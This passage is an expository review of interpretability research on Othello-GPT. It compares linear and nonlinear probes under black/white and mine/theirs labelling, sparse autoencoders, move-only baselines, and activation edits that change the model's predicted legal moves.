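# The Board Representation in Othello-GPT: Linear Probes and Dictionary Features Compared

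## The game, the model and two ways of reading its activations

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It has the architecture of the GPT language models but is trained only on game records, each a list of the squares where the players put their discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to investigate whether a network that learns to continue sequences, as language models do, only memorises correlations among the symbols or also forms an internal model of the process that produced them. In Othello, that process has an exact state, the position on the board, which a program can calculate from the rules and the moves played, so researchers can check what they find inside the network against the true board, move by move.

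Researchers seldom have an answer key like this for real language models, so Othello-GPT became a common test case in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Researchers have looked for the board in Othello-GPT's activations in two ways. They have trained small classifiers, called probes, on activations labelled with the true board, and sparse autoencoders, also called dictionaries, on the same activations without labels.

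### Othello as a list of moves

Black and White play on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns over all the discs enclosed this way. A player with no such move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

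In the starting position, with letters for rows and numbers for columns, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5. White's disc on D5 is now between two black discs in its column, so it turns black. White can answer on C4, C6 or E6. If White chooses C6, the disc on D5 turns white again because it lies on the diagonal between C6 and E4. Choosing C4 instead turns D4 white and leaves D5 black.

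The written record of the first of these games is "C5, C6". The disc on D5 has changed colour twice during those moves, but D5 can never appear in the record because the centre squares start full and nobody can play there.

The move list thus determines the board, but the colours of the discs are much harder to compute than which squares are empty. A square is empty unless it appears in the list or lies in the centre, and Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the moves can capture this. Computing colour requires knowing which discs each move flips, which depends on the position just before the move and therefore on all the earlier flips. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, similarly judges the board harder to compute than in chess because one move can recolour discs far away from it.

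An ordinary program would loop through the game and update the board after every move, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and no such loop. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that if each layer applied one move, the network would need as many layers as a game has moves. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

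### The model

Li and colleagues gave the network a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The tokens are bare index numbers, so they don't indicate that C4 lies below B4, or even that there is a board. The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, uses vectors of 512 numbers, and has about 25 million parameters. The researchers trained it only to predict the next move from the moves so far, using 20 million synthetic games.

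Those games contain legal moves and no strategy. Li and colleagues describe them as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, which are finished games, whereas Nanda describes a uniform choice among the legal moves at every turn. The two procedures differ slightly because sampling finished games would favour moves that leave more continuations open. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, checked a public corpus of 990,623 synthetic games and found no departure from a uniform choice of moves after any five-move opening common enough to test. For games like these, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and illegal moves none. To do well, the network has to distinguish legal from illegal moves, and which moves are legal depends on the board.

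Li and colleagues took the network's top prediction at each step of games held out from training and found it illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They also trained a copy without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on those games was still only 0.02%, so it cannot have relied on memorising whole sequences. A further version, trained on about 112,000 games between human players, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. "Othello-GPT" without qualification means the network trained on synthetic games, and most later studies use its published weights. For *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) instead trained their own network with 6 layers, 128 dimensions and 1.2 million parameters, so their results may not carry over to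 the larger model.

Inside the network, each move in the list has its own running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the move, and every part of every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_{h}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

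The attention heads (Att) carry information between positions. A head at move 20 can only use moves 1 to 20. It computes a weight for each of them, takes a weighted mix of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at move 20. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through a wider layer of 2,048 neurons with a nonlinear response and adds the output back to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for each possible next move.

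An activation here usually means the residual stream at one move after one layer. The choice of layer matters because the representation changes across layers. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that in deeper models the board generally becomes easier to read linearly in later layers, while the network seems to develop and use the board representation about halfway through. Some researchers count layers from one and others from zero, so the "sixth layer" in one study is "layer 5" in another.

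### Probes

A probe is a classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the board, here the state of one square. The researcher replays each game with a rules engine, records the true state of the square after every move, and trains the probe to reproduce those labels. A linear probe has the form

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the activation and $W$ is a matrix with three rows of 512 numbers, one row for each state the square can have. Each row gives a score, its dot product with the activation, and the softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. For the whole board this comes to 64 × 3 = 192 rows.

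A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations, such as one direction being strong only when another is weak. Nanda warns that a strong enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activation and work out the board by itself, in which case we would learn little about the network from its success. A linear probe is far less able to do this, because it can succeed only if the activations for the square's different states are already separated along some direction in the 512-dimensional space.

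The comparison with dictionaries needs that direction, and getting it from the probe takes a small step. Adding the same vector to all three rows of $W$ does not change the probabilities, so a single row has no fixed meaning. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) therefore subtracts the mean of the rows before comparing probes. Nanda takes differences between rows, using the "mine" row minus the "theirs" row for the owner of a disc, and the "empty" row minus the average of the other two for whether there is a disc.

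"Mine" and "theirs" belong to the second of two labelling schemes. Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Nanda labelled it relative to the player about to move, as mine, theirs or empty. Here are two of the centre squares under both schemes in the game that begins C5, C6:

| Moves so far | Player to move | D4, black/white | D4, mine/theirs | D5, black/white | D5, mine/theirs |
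|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | black | mine | white | theirs |
| C5 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |
| C5, C6 | Black | black | mine | white | theirs |

The disc on D4 never turns over, so its black/white label stays the same while its mine/theirs label alternates. On D5, the black/white label alternates and the mine/theirs label stays the same. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two schemes, so they contain the same information about the board. But they are different targets for a linear probe, and the choice between them determined whether linear probes worked on this network.

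Nanda and colleagues assign the relative labels by move number, with Black as "mine" on odd moves and White on even ones. Cao and colleagues observe that the game records they use omit passes, so after a pass one colour moves twice in a row and this method gives the wrong labels. They replay every game to establish whose turn it is.

### Sparse autoencoders

The case for dictionaries rests on the superposition hypothesis, which He et al. take as their starting point. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction, and that these directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm because only a few features are active on any one input. If the hypothesis is right, one should be able to recover the features by searching for a large set of directions from which a few at a time are enough to rebuild each activation.

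A sparse autoencoder carries out that search. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, who trained more than 500 of them on Othello-GPT, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, one for each dictionary feature. Cao and colleagues use 8,192 features for an activation of 512 dimensions. The ReLU sets most of the numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining feature by its own unit vector, a column of $W_d$, and adds the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. The terms $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets.

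Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The penalty is meant to reduce the number of active features, whose average over inputs is called L0. Gradient training cannot minimise a count directly, so the penalty uses the sum instead. This also pushes feature activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction, and several newer designs exist mainly to correct this.

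A dictionary feature has two directions. Its encoder row determines when it is active, and its decoder column is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Training does not force the two to match. A probe has only a reading direction, so any comparison between a probe and a feature must specify whether it uses the feature's encoder or decoder direction.

The larger difference is that training a probe requires board labels, while training a dictionary does not. For a probe on D5, the researcher supplies the true state of D5 for every activation and trains the probe only to predict that state. A dictionary is trained on activations alone, and the loss has no term for squares, colours or the board. Researchers use labels only afterwards, to check whether any of the finished features track a square.

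It is not obvious that any dictionary feature should match the state of a single square. A dictionary with exactly one feature for each state of each square would need 64 active features at every position. One feature for a common cluster of discs could replace several of these, so a sparsity penalty might well lead to features that do not match the squares, even when a probe can read the squares easily. A successful probe shows that the information is there in linear form, but not whether the network treats each square as a separate unit. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favors dictionaries as the more robust guide to compositional features and argues that linear probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. Whether that judgment is fair depends on how much of the board each method recovers, which can be measured.

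### Measures

Four measures recur in the studies.

- Accuracy is the share of squares, over many positions, that a classifier labels correctly. Always answering "empty" already scores about 53% in Li and colleagues' data.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the classifier's positive answers are right) and recall (how many of the true cases it catches), and it suits properties that are rarely true.
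- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions: 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically come out within about 0.035 of zero, by Cao and colleagues' figure.

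### The studies, 2022 to 2026

- 2022: Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, read the board with nonlinear probes after linear ones had done poorly, and changed the predicted moves by editing activations.
- 2023: Nanda found that linear probes work with mine/theirs labels. Nanda and colleagues tested this systematically and edited the board by adding probe directions. Hazineh and colleagues made linear edits layer by layer.
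- 2024: He and colleagues trained dictionaries on their smaller model, reported every type of feature that probes had found, and traced circuits between features. Karvonen and colleagues devised two scores for how much of the board a dictionary captures. Lin and colleagues, whose work Cao and colleagues summarise, linked the flipping of discs to individual neurons.
- 2025: *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* compared dictionaries with linear probes across the layers of the network.
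- 2026: Lee and colleagues showed that the separate probe directions share a common structure of squares and colours. Cao and colleagues used both probes and dictionaries to detect illegal moves.

Researchers first found the board in Othello-GPT's activations by training linear probes on labeled board states. They later trained dictionaries on the activations alone. The question is whether both methods found the same representation of the board.

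## Reading the board with trained probes

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes on Othello-GPT. They trained the probes with black/white labels on 80% of the data from each layer and counted errors on the rest. Their best linear probe mislabelled 20.4% of squares. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

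That conclusion depended on the labels. In 2023 Nanda relabelled the squares as mine, theirs or empty, and linear probes then read the board almost perfectly from the same network. Later studies repeated the result on other networks and worked out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network and how much the list of moves alone would give.

### Black, white or empty

A probe's error rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Always answering "empty" is wrong for 47% of squares. Li and colleagues also trained their probes on a network with random weights. This baseline is harder to beat because the network's attention layers still mix vectors from earlier moves into each activation, which gives the probe some information about those moves. The table gives the range of error rates over the eight layers.

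| Network | Linear probe, errors (%) | Nonlinear probe, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on human games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

With linear probes, the network trained on synthetic games does only five to seven points better than the random one, but with nonlinear probes the gap is more than 20 points at most layers.

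The random network provides some evidence that a nonlinear probe does not simply extract the moves and work out the board by itself. Adding a hidden layer to the probe improves its accuracy on the random network by less than three points, so the probe evidently cannot work out the whole board from whatever record of the moves it finds there. This evidence is not decisive, because trained weights may encode the moves in a form that a probe can use more easily. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rises with the number of hidden units, which leaves open how much the probe itself contributes.

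Each square has its own vector of probe weights. When these vectors were projected into a few dimensions and neighbouring squares were joined with lines, the result resembled a warped Othello board. The random network gave a more jumbled version of the same grid. Nothing in the probes' training links a square to its neighbours, so the pattern suggested that the separate directions have something in common. Lee and colleagues later investigated this with probes built for the purpose.

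### Mine, theirs or empty

Nanda arrived at the relative labels by studying single neurons. Some were active only on odd moves in some games and only on even moves in others. One neuron in layer 5 appeared to respond on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white (he numbers the columns from zero). Black plays the odd moves, so the apparent trigger is the same in both cases, with an opponent's disc ("theirs") on D1 and one of the current player's own ("mine") on E2.

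Nanda then trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to play and another only on positions with White to play. Both were nearly perfect. The Black probe worked fairly well on White's positions once he swapped its predictions of black and white, though it was worse in the corners. The directions of the two probes were nearly the negatives of each other. The work took about 20 hours. Nanda left out the first and last few moves of each game, which made his task somewhat easier than that of Li and colleagues.

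Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello-GPT paper, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Wattenberg then joined Nanda and Andrew Lee to test the question systematically.

For that test, Nanda and colleagues trained one linear probe per layer on all moves, with mine/theirs labels. They had 3.5 million games to train on, although the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples, and they measured accuracy on 1,000 further games. These are their results in percent, with their numbering of the layers:

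| Layer | Linear, random network | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Another baseline ignores the network and gives the most common state of each square at each move number. It scores 61.8%.

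Linear probes trained with black/white labels reach at most 75% accuracy at any layer. With mine/theirs labels, their accuracy starts above 90% and reaches 99.6%, higher than the best nonlinear probe trained with black/white labels.

The probes on the random network in the table score about 35%, close to what guessing among three answers would score. Always answering "empty" would score 53%, and Li and colleagues got 71% or more from linear probes on their random network. A probe that had learned anything from its labels should at least match the score from always answering "empty", so the baseline of Li and colleagues is more informative.

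The row for layer 0 also contains an odd figure. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, this row refers to the residual stream before the first layer, when the vector contains only the latest move and its place in the list. The two black/white columns start close to the 61.8% baseline, as expected with so little information, but the mine/theirs column starts at 90.9%. In the same paper, a probe at that point separates empty from occupied squares with only 76.8% accuracy, and identifying a square's full state requires knowing whether it is empty. The mine/theirs column is therefore probably one layer ahead of the others, with its first entry taken after the first layer. Moving it down by one row changes its values by less than a percentage point from layer 4 onwards, and the linear probe is still more accurate than the nonlinear one at every layer.

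### Why relabelling matters

Some short algebra shows how a change of labels can move a linear probe from 75% to 99%. Take a square with a disc on it. Let $c$ be the colour of the disc and $p$ the player to move, with Black coded as +1 and White as −1. The product

$$m = c \cdot p$$

is +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It is the mine/theirs label. Since $p^2 = 1$, multiplying both sides by $p$ gives $c = m \cdot p$. Each label is the other one multiplied by the player to move.

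Now suppose the network stores $m$ along one direction of the activation and $p$ along another. A linear probe for "mine" only needs the direction of $m$. A linear probe for "black" has to make do with a weighted sum of the two,

$$s = a\,m + b\,p + k,$$

and answer "black" when $s$ is positive. There are four cases:

| $m$ | $p$ | Colour $c = m \cdot p$ | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|
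| +1 | +1 | black | $a + b + k > 0$ |
| −1 | −1 | black | $-a - b + k > 0$ |
| +1 | −1 | white | $a - b + k < 0$ |
| −1 | +1 | white | $-a + b + k < 0$ |

Adding the two conditions for black gives $k > 0$, and adding the two for white gives $k < 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. If the four cases are equally common, the usual training loss is smallest when all three weights are zero, and the probe then predicts the colour no better than chance.

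A hidden layer removes the obstacle. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the product exactly:

$$m \cdot p = \text{ReLU}(m + p) + \text{ReLU}(-m - p) - 1$$

When $m$ and $p$ agree, one of the units gives 2 and the result is +1. When they differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. This operation is an exclusive or (XOR). Nanda conjectured that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues had learned to compute it by reading "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and combining the two. He did not examine how those probes worked internally, so the conjecture rests on how well it fits the other results.

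This account fits the probe results closely. If the data contain only Black's positions, $p$ is always +1 and the colour is $m$; if they contain only White's, $p$ is always −1 and the colour is $-m$. Separate linear probes for the two players should then both work and point in opposite directions, as Nanda's did. The account also gives roughly the right accuracy for the linear probes that failed. In the data of Li and colleagues, 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc at random would score 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. Their linear probes scored between 76.9% and 79.6%.

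If the network had instead stored absolute colour along its own direction, black/white probes would have succeeded and mine/theirs probes would have failed, because "mine" would have been the product of colour and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot form. Comparing the two sets of probes therefore shows which code the network has in linear form.

The relative code suits the task because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" can therefore apply one set of weights to both players. With absolute colours, it would need separate versions of each rule for Black and White. Many of the attention heads have a matching pattern. At each move they attend only to one player's earlier moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

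The activations represent the board linearly if its squares are labelled mine and theirs, but nonlinearly if they are labelled black and white, so Nanda and colleagues do not present their result as a refutation of Li and colleagues. They warn more generally that a probe can only test for a property the researcher has thought of. They illustrate this with an imagined network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. A researcher who probes for distance will call the representation nonlinear, whereas one who is thinking of Newton's law, which uses the squared distance, will call it linear. Low accuracy from a linear probe may therefore mean that the network lacks the information, that it holds the information in nonlinear form, or that the researcher chose an awkward label. Methods without labels, such as dictionaries, are appealing largely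 because they do not depend on this choice.

### A second network, smaller networks and flipped discs

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* repeated the comparison on a newly trained network of the same size. Linear probes with black/white labels scored between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. With mine/theirs labels they scored 90.8% after the first layer, 94.8% after the second, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% from the sixth onwards. These figures nearly match those for the original network, so the relative code does not appear to be specific to one training run.

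Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with between one and eight layers and with one or eight attention heads. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and the larger ones exceeded 99%. A probe after the first layer did about equally well in networks with one, four and eight layers, so the first layer seems to represent the board about as well whether or not later layers can refine it.

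Linear probes can read more than the current board. Nanda and colleagues also trained them to predict, for each square, whether the latest move had flipped the disc on it. Because most squares are not flipped on a given move, they reported F1 instead of accuracy. F1 rose from 74.8% in the earliest layer they list to a peak of 97.1%, and was still 96.3% in the last.

A flipped disc always belongs to the player who has just moved, so it counts as "theirs" for the player to move next. But most discs that count as "theirs" have not just flipped, and the position alone does not show which ones have, since different last moves can lead to the same board. The flip probes must therefore read something that the board probes do not. Nanda and colleagues had not expected this result. Knowing which discs flipped would help a network update the board move by move, but this network has too few layers to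 do that. They took the result as a clue to how the network computes the board, but did not claim to know what the flip information is for.

### How much the moves alone explain

Part of a probe's accuracy comes from information that is easy to get from the list of moves. The list shows which squares are empty, and a disc that has never been flipped still has the colour of the player who placed it. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurately the board can be predicted from such information without access to the network's activations.

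Garg trained classifiers on three summaries of the moves, none of which simulates a flip. The simplest contains only the move number and the position of the square. The next adds whether any of the last four moves was on the square, which player made it, and how far the latest move was from the square. The fullest also records whether anyone has ever played on the square, and if so, which player and how many moves ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. With black/white labels, accuracy is 0.62 for the simplest summary, 0.66 for the next and 0.80 for the fullest.

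Garg treats the last figure as a floor for judging probes. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board completely. The normalised score is the share of the distance between floor and ceiling that a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the summary of moves, and a negative score means it does worse. For the probes, Garg used Othello-GPT's published weights and 1,000 new random games. He took eight positions from each game and kept a fifth of the games for the final test.

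| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | $U$, linear | Nonlinear probe | $U$, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white | 0.80 | 0.745 | −0.30 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| Mine/theirs | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.92 | 0.985 | 0.92 |

A linear probe trained on the network's activations with black/white labels does worse than a classifier that doesn't use the network. With mine/theirs labels, the probe closes 92% of the gap to a perfect score, and adding a hidden layer to it does not improve the score.

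Garg also tested what the activations add to the summary of moves by training one linear probe on the summary alone and another on the summary and the activation together. With black/white labels, adding the activation changed accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767. With mine/theirs labels, it raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989, a gain of 0.180 before rounding. That gain must come from the effect of flips, since the summary already covers everything else about the board.

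Garg's summary records who placed each disc relative to the player about to move, so a linear probe for absolute colour faces the same multiplication in the summary as in the activation. It is therefore unsurprising that combining the two does not improve the black/white result. The network plainly does track flips, but the figure of −0.001 shows that a linear black/white probe cannot read them. The comparison with the floor of 0.80 is more reliable, because there the classifier on the summary could combine its inputs nonlinearly.

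Garg's nonlinear black/white probe, with a $U$ of 0.45, also looks worse than it should. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square and treats the accuracies as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe reached 98.3%, which would be a $U$ of about 0.9 against a floor of 0.80. Their sample contains a larger share of empty squares, so the comparison is only rough. The floor is also uncertain. A classifier that guessed at flips by rule of thumb would do better than one that ignores them, and using it as the floor would lower every probe's $U$.

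The mine/theirs result remains strong after such corrections. On occupied squares alone, the fullest summary gives the right owner only 65% of the time. About 54% of the squares in Garg's sample are occupied, so even if every error of the mine/theirs probe fell on one of them, the probe would still be right on about 97% of the discs. First-layer accuracy in the network of Hazineh and colleagues is about 91%, some ten points above the floor set by placement without flips, which suggests that a single layer already captures part of the effect of flips.

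### Some squares are easier to read than others

Accuracy varies between squares and moves, even when it averages 99% overall. Li and colleagues sorted their results by how long a square had been in its current state. Their nonlinear probes of moderate size were less accurate for squares that had just changed, or had not changed for a long time, than for those in between. Nanda and colleagues found that their linear probes lose accuracy towards the end of the game.

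Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, suggest why some squares should be harder to read. Many positions contain discs whose colour doesn't affect which next moves are legal. A network trained only to predict the next move has no immediate use for the state of those squares. Vafa and colleagues had earlier found Othello networks unreliable at telling apart boards that allow the same next moves, and Rofin and colleagues wanted to explain why.

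They trained their own network, with 6 layers and 256 dimensions, on about 5 million random games. They used relative labels, coding a square as 1 for the active player's disc, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for empty, and scored linear probes by the correlation between predicted and true values. They then divided the occupied squares in each position into those where flipping the disc would change the set of legal moves and those where it would not. At every layer, probes did better on the squares that affected the legal moves, and the gap widened with depth. Probe performance on the other occupied squares was still well above chance.

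To find out where each kind of representation comes from, Rofin and colleagues looked at how the training signal reaches the weights that produce an activation at, say, move 20. It can do so in three ways. The first is direct, because the prediction at move 20 depends on that activation. The second, which they call pre-caching, comes from predictions at later moves, where attention heads read the activation. The third comes from weight sharing. The network applies the same weights at every move, so what it learns at other moves also changes what it computes at move 20.

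They first trained the network fully and fitted probes to it. Then they retrained it from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order, and measured at each step how far each of the three signals moved the activation along the probe direction towards its final value. For squares that matter for the next move, the direct signal made a positive contribution, with a 95% interval of 2.85 to 12.38 in their units. For squares that don't matter for the next move, the interval was −4.69 to 2.74, so the contribution was indistinguishable from zero. The signals from later moves and from shared weights were positive even for these squares, and together they explain why the network represents these squares at all.

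The evidence for this account comes from a single training run of a smaller network, and the analysis of the training signal covers only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The comparison of probe accuracies is simpler and doesn't depend on that analysis. The comparison may also be relevant to the drop in accuracy late in the game. As the board fills up, fewer discs lie on a line with an empty square, so more of them stop mattering for the next move. Nanda and colleagues left open whether the network stops tracking the full board at that stage because predicting moves no longer requires it, or uses other methods because it can't track the board well enough.

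The unevenness matters when comparing probes with dictionaries because probes hide it. A probe is trained to find any trace of a square, strong or weak, whereas using a feature for a faint signal does little to improve a sparse dictionary's training objective.

### Reading the board and using it

High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. Nanda lists several ways a successful probe can mislead. The property it reads may be a by-product of another computation, or the probe may pick up something that later layers derive from the board instead of the representation the moves depend on. His own probe ran the second risk, because he trained it on activations after layer 6 and later found that the board representation is complete by layer 4. The probe happened to work on layer 4 too, without retraining, and Nanda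 and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers have similar directions.

Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the board is complete in an earlier layer than the legal moves, as it should be if the network derives the moves from the board. For each position, they noted the earliest layer at which the probes get all 64 squares right. They then applied the network's final output map to the activations of each layer and noted the earliest one at which the legal moves rank highest. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The same was true when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

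They suggest that this happens because the end of the game allows shortcuts. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a rough rule about an empty square and its neighbours may be enough. The board representation still matters late in the game, since editing it changed the predicted moves. But even when the activations encode the board correctly, the model may not have used it to make a particular prediction.

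The one-layer networks of Hazineh and colleagues are the clearest example of a board representation that a probe can read but the network does not appear to use. A linear probe reads the board from these networks about as well as from the first layer of the full network, and their predictions are legal about 95% of the time. But when Hazineh and colleagues altered the board in the activations of a one-layer network, its predictions did not change to match.

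## Changing the represented board and watching the moves

Probes show that the activations contain the board. To find out whether the predicted moves depend on it, researchers edit the activations while the network is running so that they encode a different board, then check whether the network predicts the moves that are legal on that board. If it does, the edit changed something the network uses to predict moves. If the predictions still fit the old board, the network may predict moves some other way, or the edit may have missed part of what it uses.

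After Black opens with C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an edit changes D5 in the represented board from black to white, or from "theirs" to "mine" for the player to move. C6 becomes illegal because the disc it would have captured on the diagonal is now White's. B5, D3 and F5 become legal because White can now capture C5, D4 or E5 by trapping it against D5. A successful edit must therefore remove one move, add three, and leave C4 and E6 legal. No real game reaches this board, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white, so the network could not find the right moves by relying on a memorized position from training.

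Li and colleagues built a benchmark of such cases, each with a partial game, a square and the state to give it. In 1,000 cases the new board is reachable by legal play, and in another 1,000 it is not. To score a case, they count the legal moves on the new board, take that many of the network's top predictions, and add up the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. There are as many predictions as legal moves, so each illegal prediction leaves out a legal move and counts as two errors. Without any edit, the network averages 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the others. These baselines are low because changing one disc alters only about two legal moves on average.

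### Gradient edits and vector addition

A nonlinear probe has no single direction to push along, so Li and colleagues ran gradient descent on the activation itself:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss between the probe's output and the desired board $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Probe training uses this loss to update the probe's weights, but the edit keeps those weights fixed and changes the activation until the probe outputs $B'$.

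They edited only the activations at the latest move's position in the sequence, and got their best results by starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit after every later layer. Repeating the edit matters because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves, whose activations still match the old board. In one example, they changed the colour of the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe's output returned to the old colour by the next layer. The new colour persisted after further edits in later layers.

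This procedure reduced the average error to 0.12 on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. The probe plays no part in producing the moves, so the predictions would not have changed to fit the new board if the edit had only fooled the probe. Gradient descent can sometimes fool a classifier in this way, by finding an activation that changes its output without representing anything the rest of the network uses.

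Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. They used the same scoring and 1,000 test cases, and added a second kind of edit, which erases a disc by pushing its square towards "empty". The last column of the table gives the share of the baseline errors that each edit removes.

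| Edit | Method | Errors without edit | Errors with edit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | Gradient, nonlinear probe | 2.723 | 0.12 | 96% |
| Flip a disc's colour | Add linear probe direction | 2.723 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Erase a disc | Gradient, nonlinear probe | 2.73 | 0.11 | 96% |
| Erase a disc | Add linear probe direction | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Undo a flip just made | Subtract "flipped" direction | 1.686 | 0.486 | 71% |

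An average of 0.10 errors amounts to about one wrong square in 20 edits, and 0.02 to one in 100. For flipping colours, the gap between 0.12 and 0.10 is too small to rank the two methods, and Nanda and colleagues call them equally effective. The advantage of the addition is that the change is known. It moved the activation along a single vector, and the predictions changed accordingly.

The relation between the two labelling schemes may explain why the gradient edits also worked. Flipping a disc doesn't change whose turn it is, so at any given position, changing a disc's colour is the same as changing its owner. The gradient through the black/white probe therefore probably pointed roughly along the mine/theirs direction, although Li and colleagues had no linear probe that could have shown this.

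Erasing a disc takes the network further from its training data than flipping one does, because in the training games a square is never empty once a move there is in the list. The error of 0.02 shows that later layers still use the edited state of the square.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction of their "flipped" probe for a disc that the latest move had flipped, then checked whether the predictions fitted the board without that flip. Most of the errors disappeared, which they take as a sign that the flip information matters for the next move. But every disc that has just flipped counts as "theirs", so the "flipped" and "theirs" directions for a square may well overlap. Subtracting the "flipped" direction would then also subtract part of the "theirs" direction, and the edit might work partly by changing the represented owner.

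### Where in the network an edit works

All these results involve edits at several layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions change only if the edit covers enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream before the edit, or that the network may repair its own computation after a disturbance, as researchers have observed in language models.

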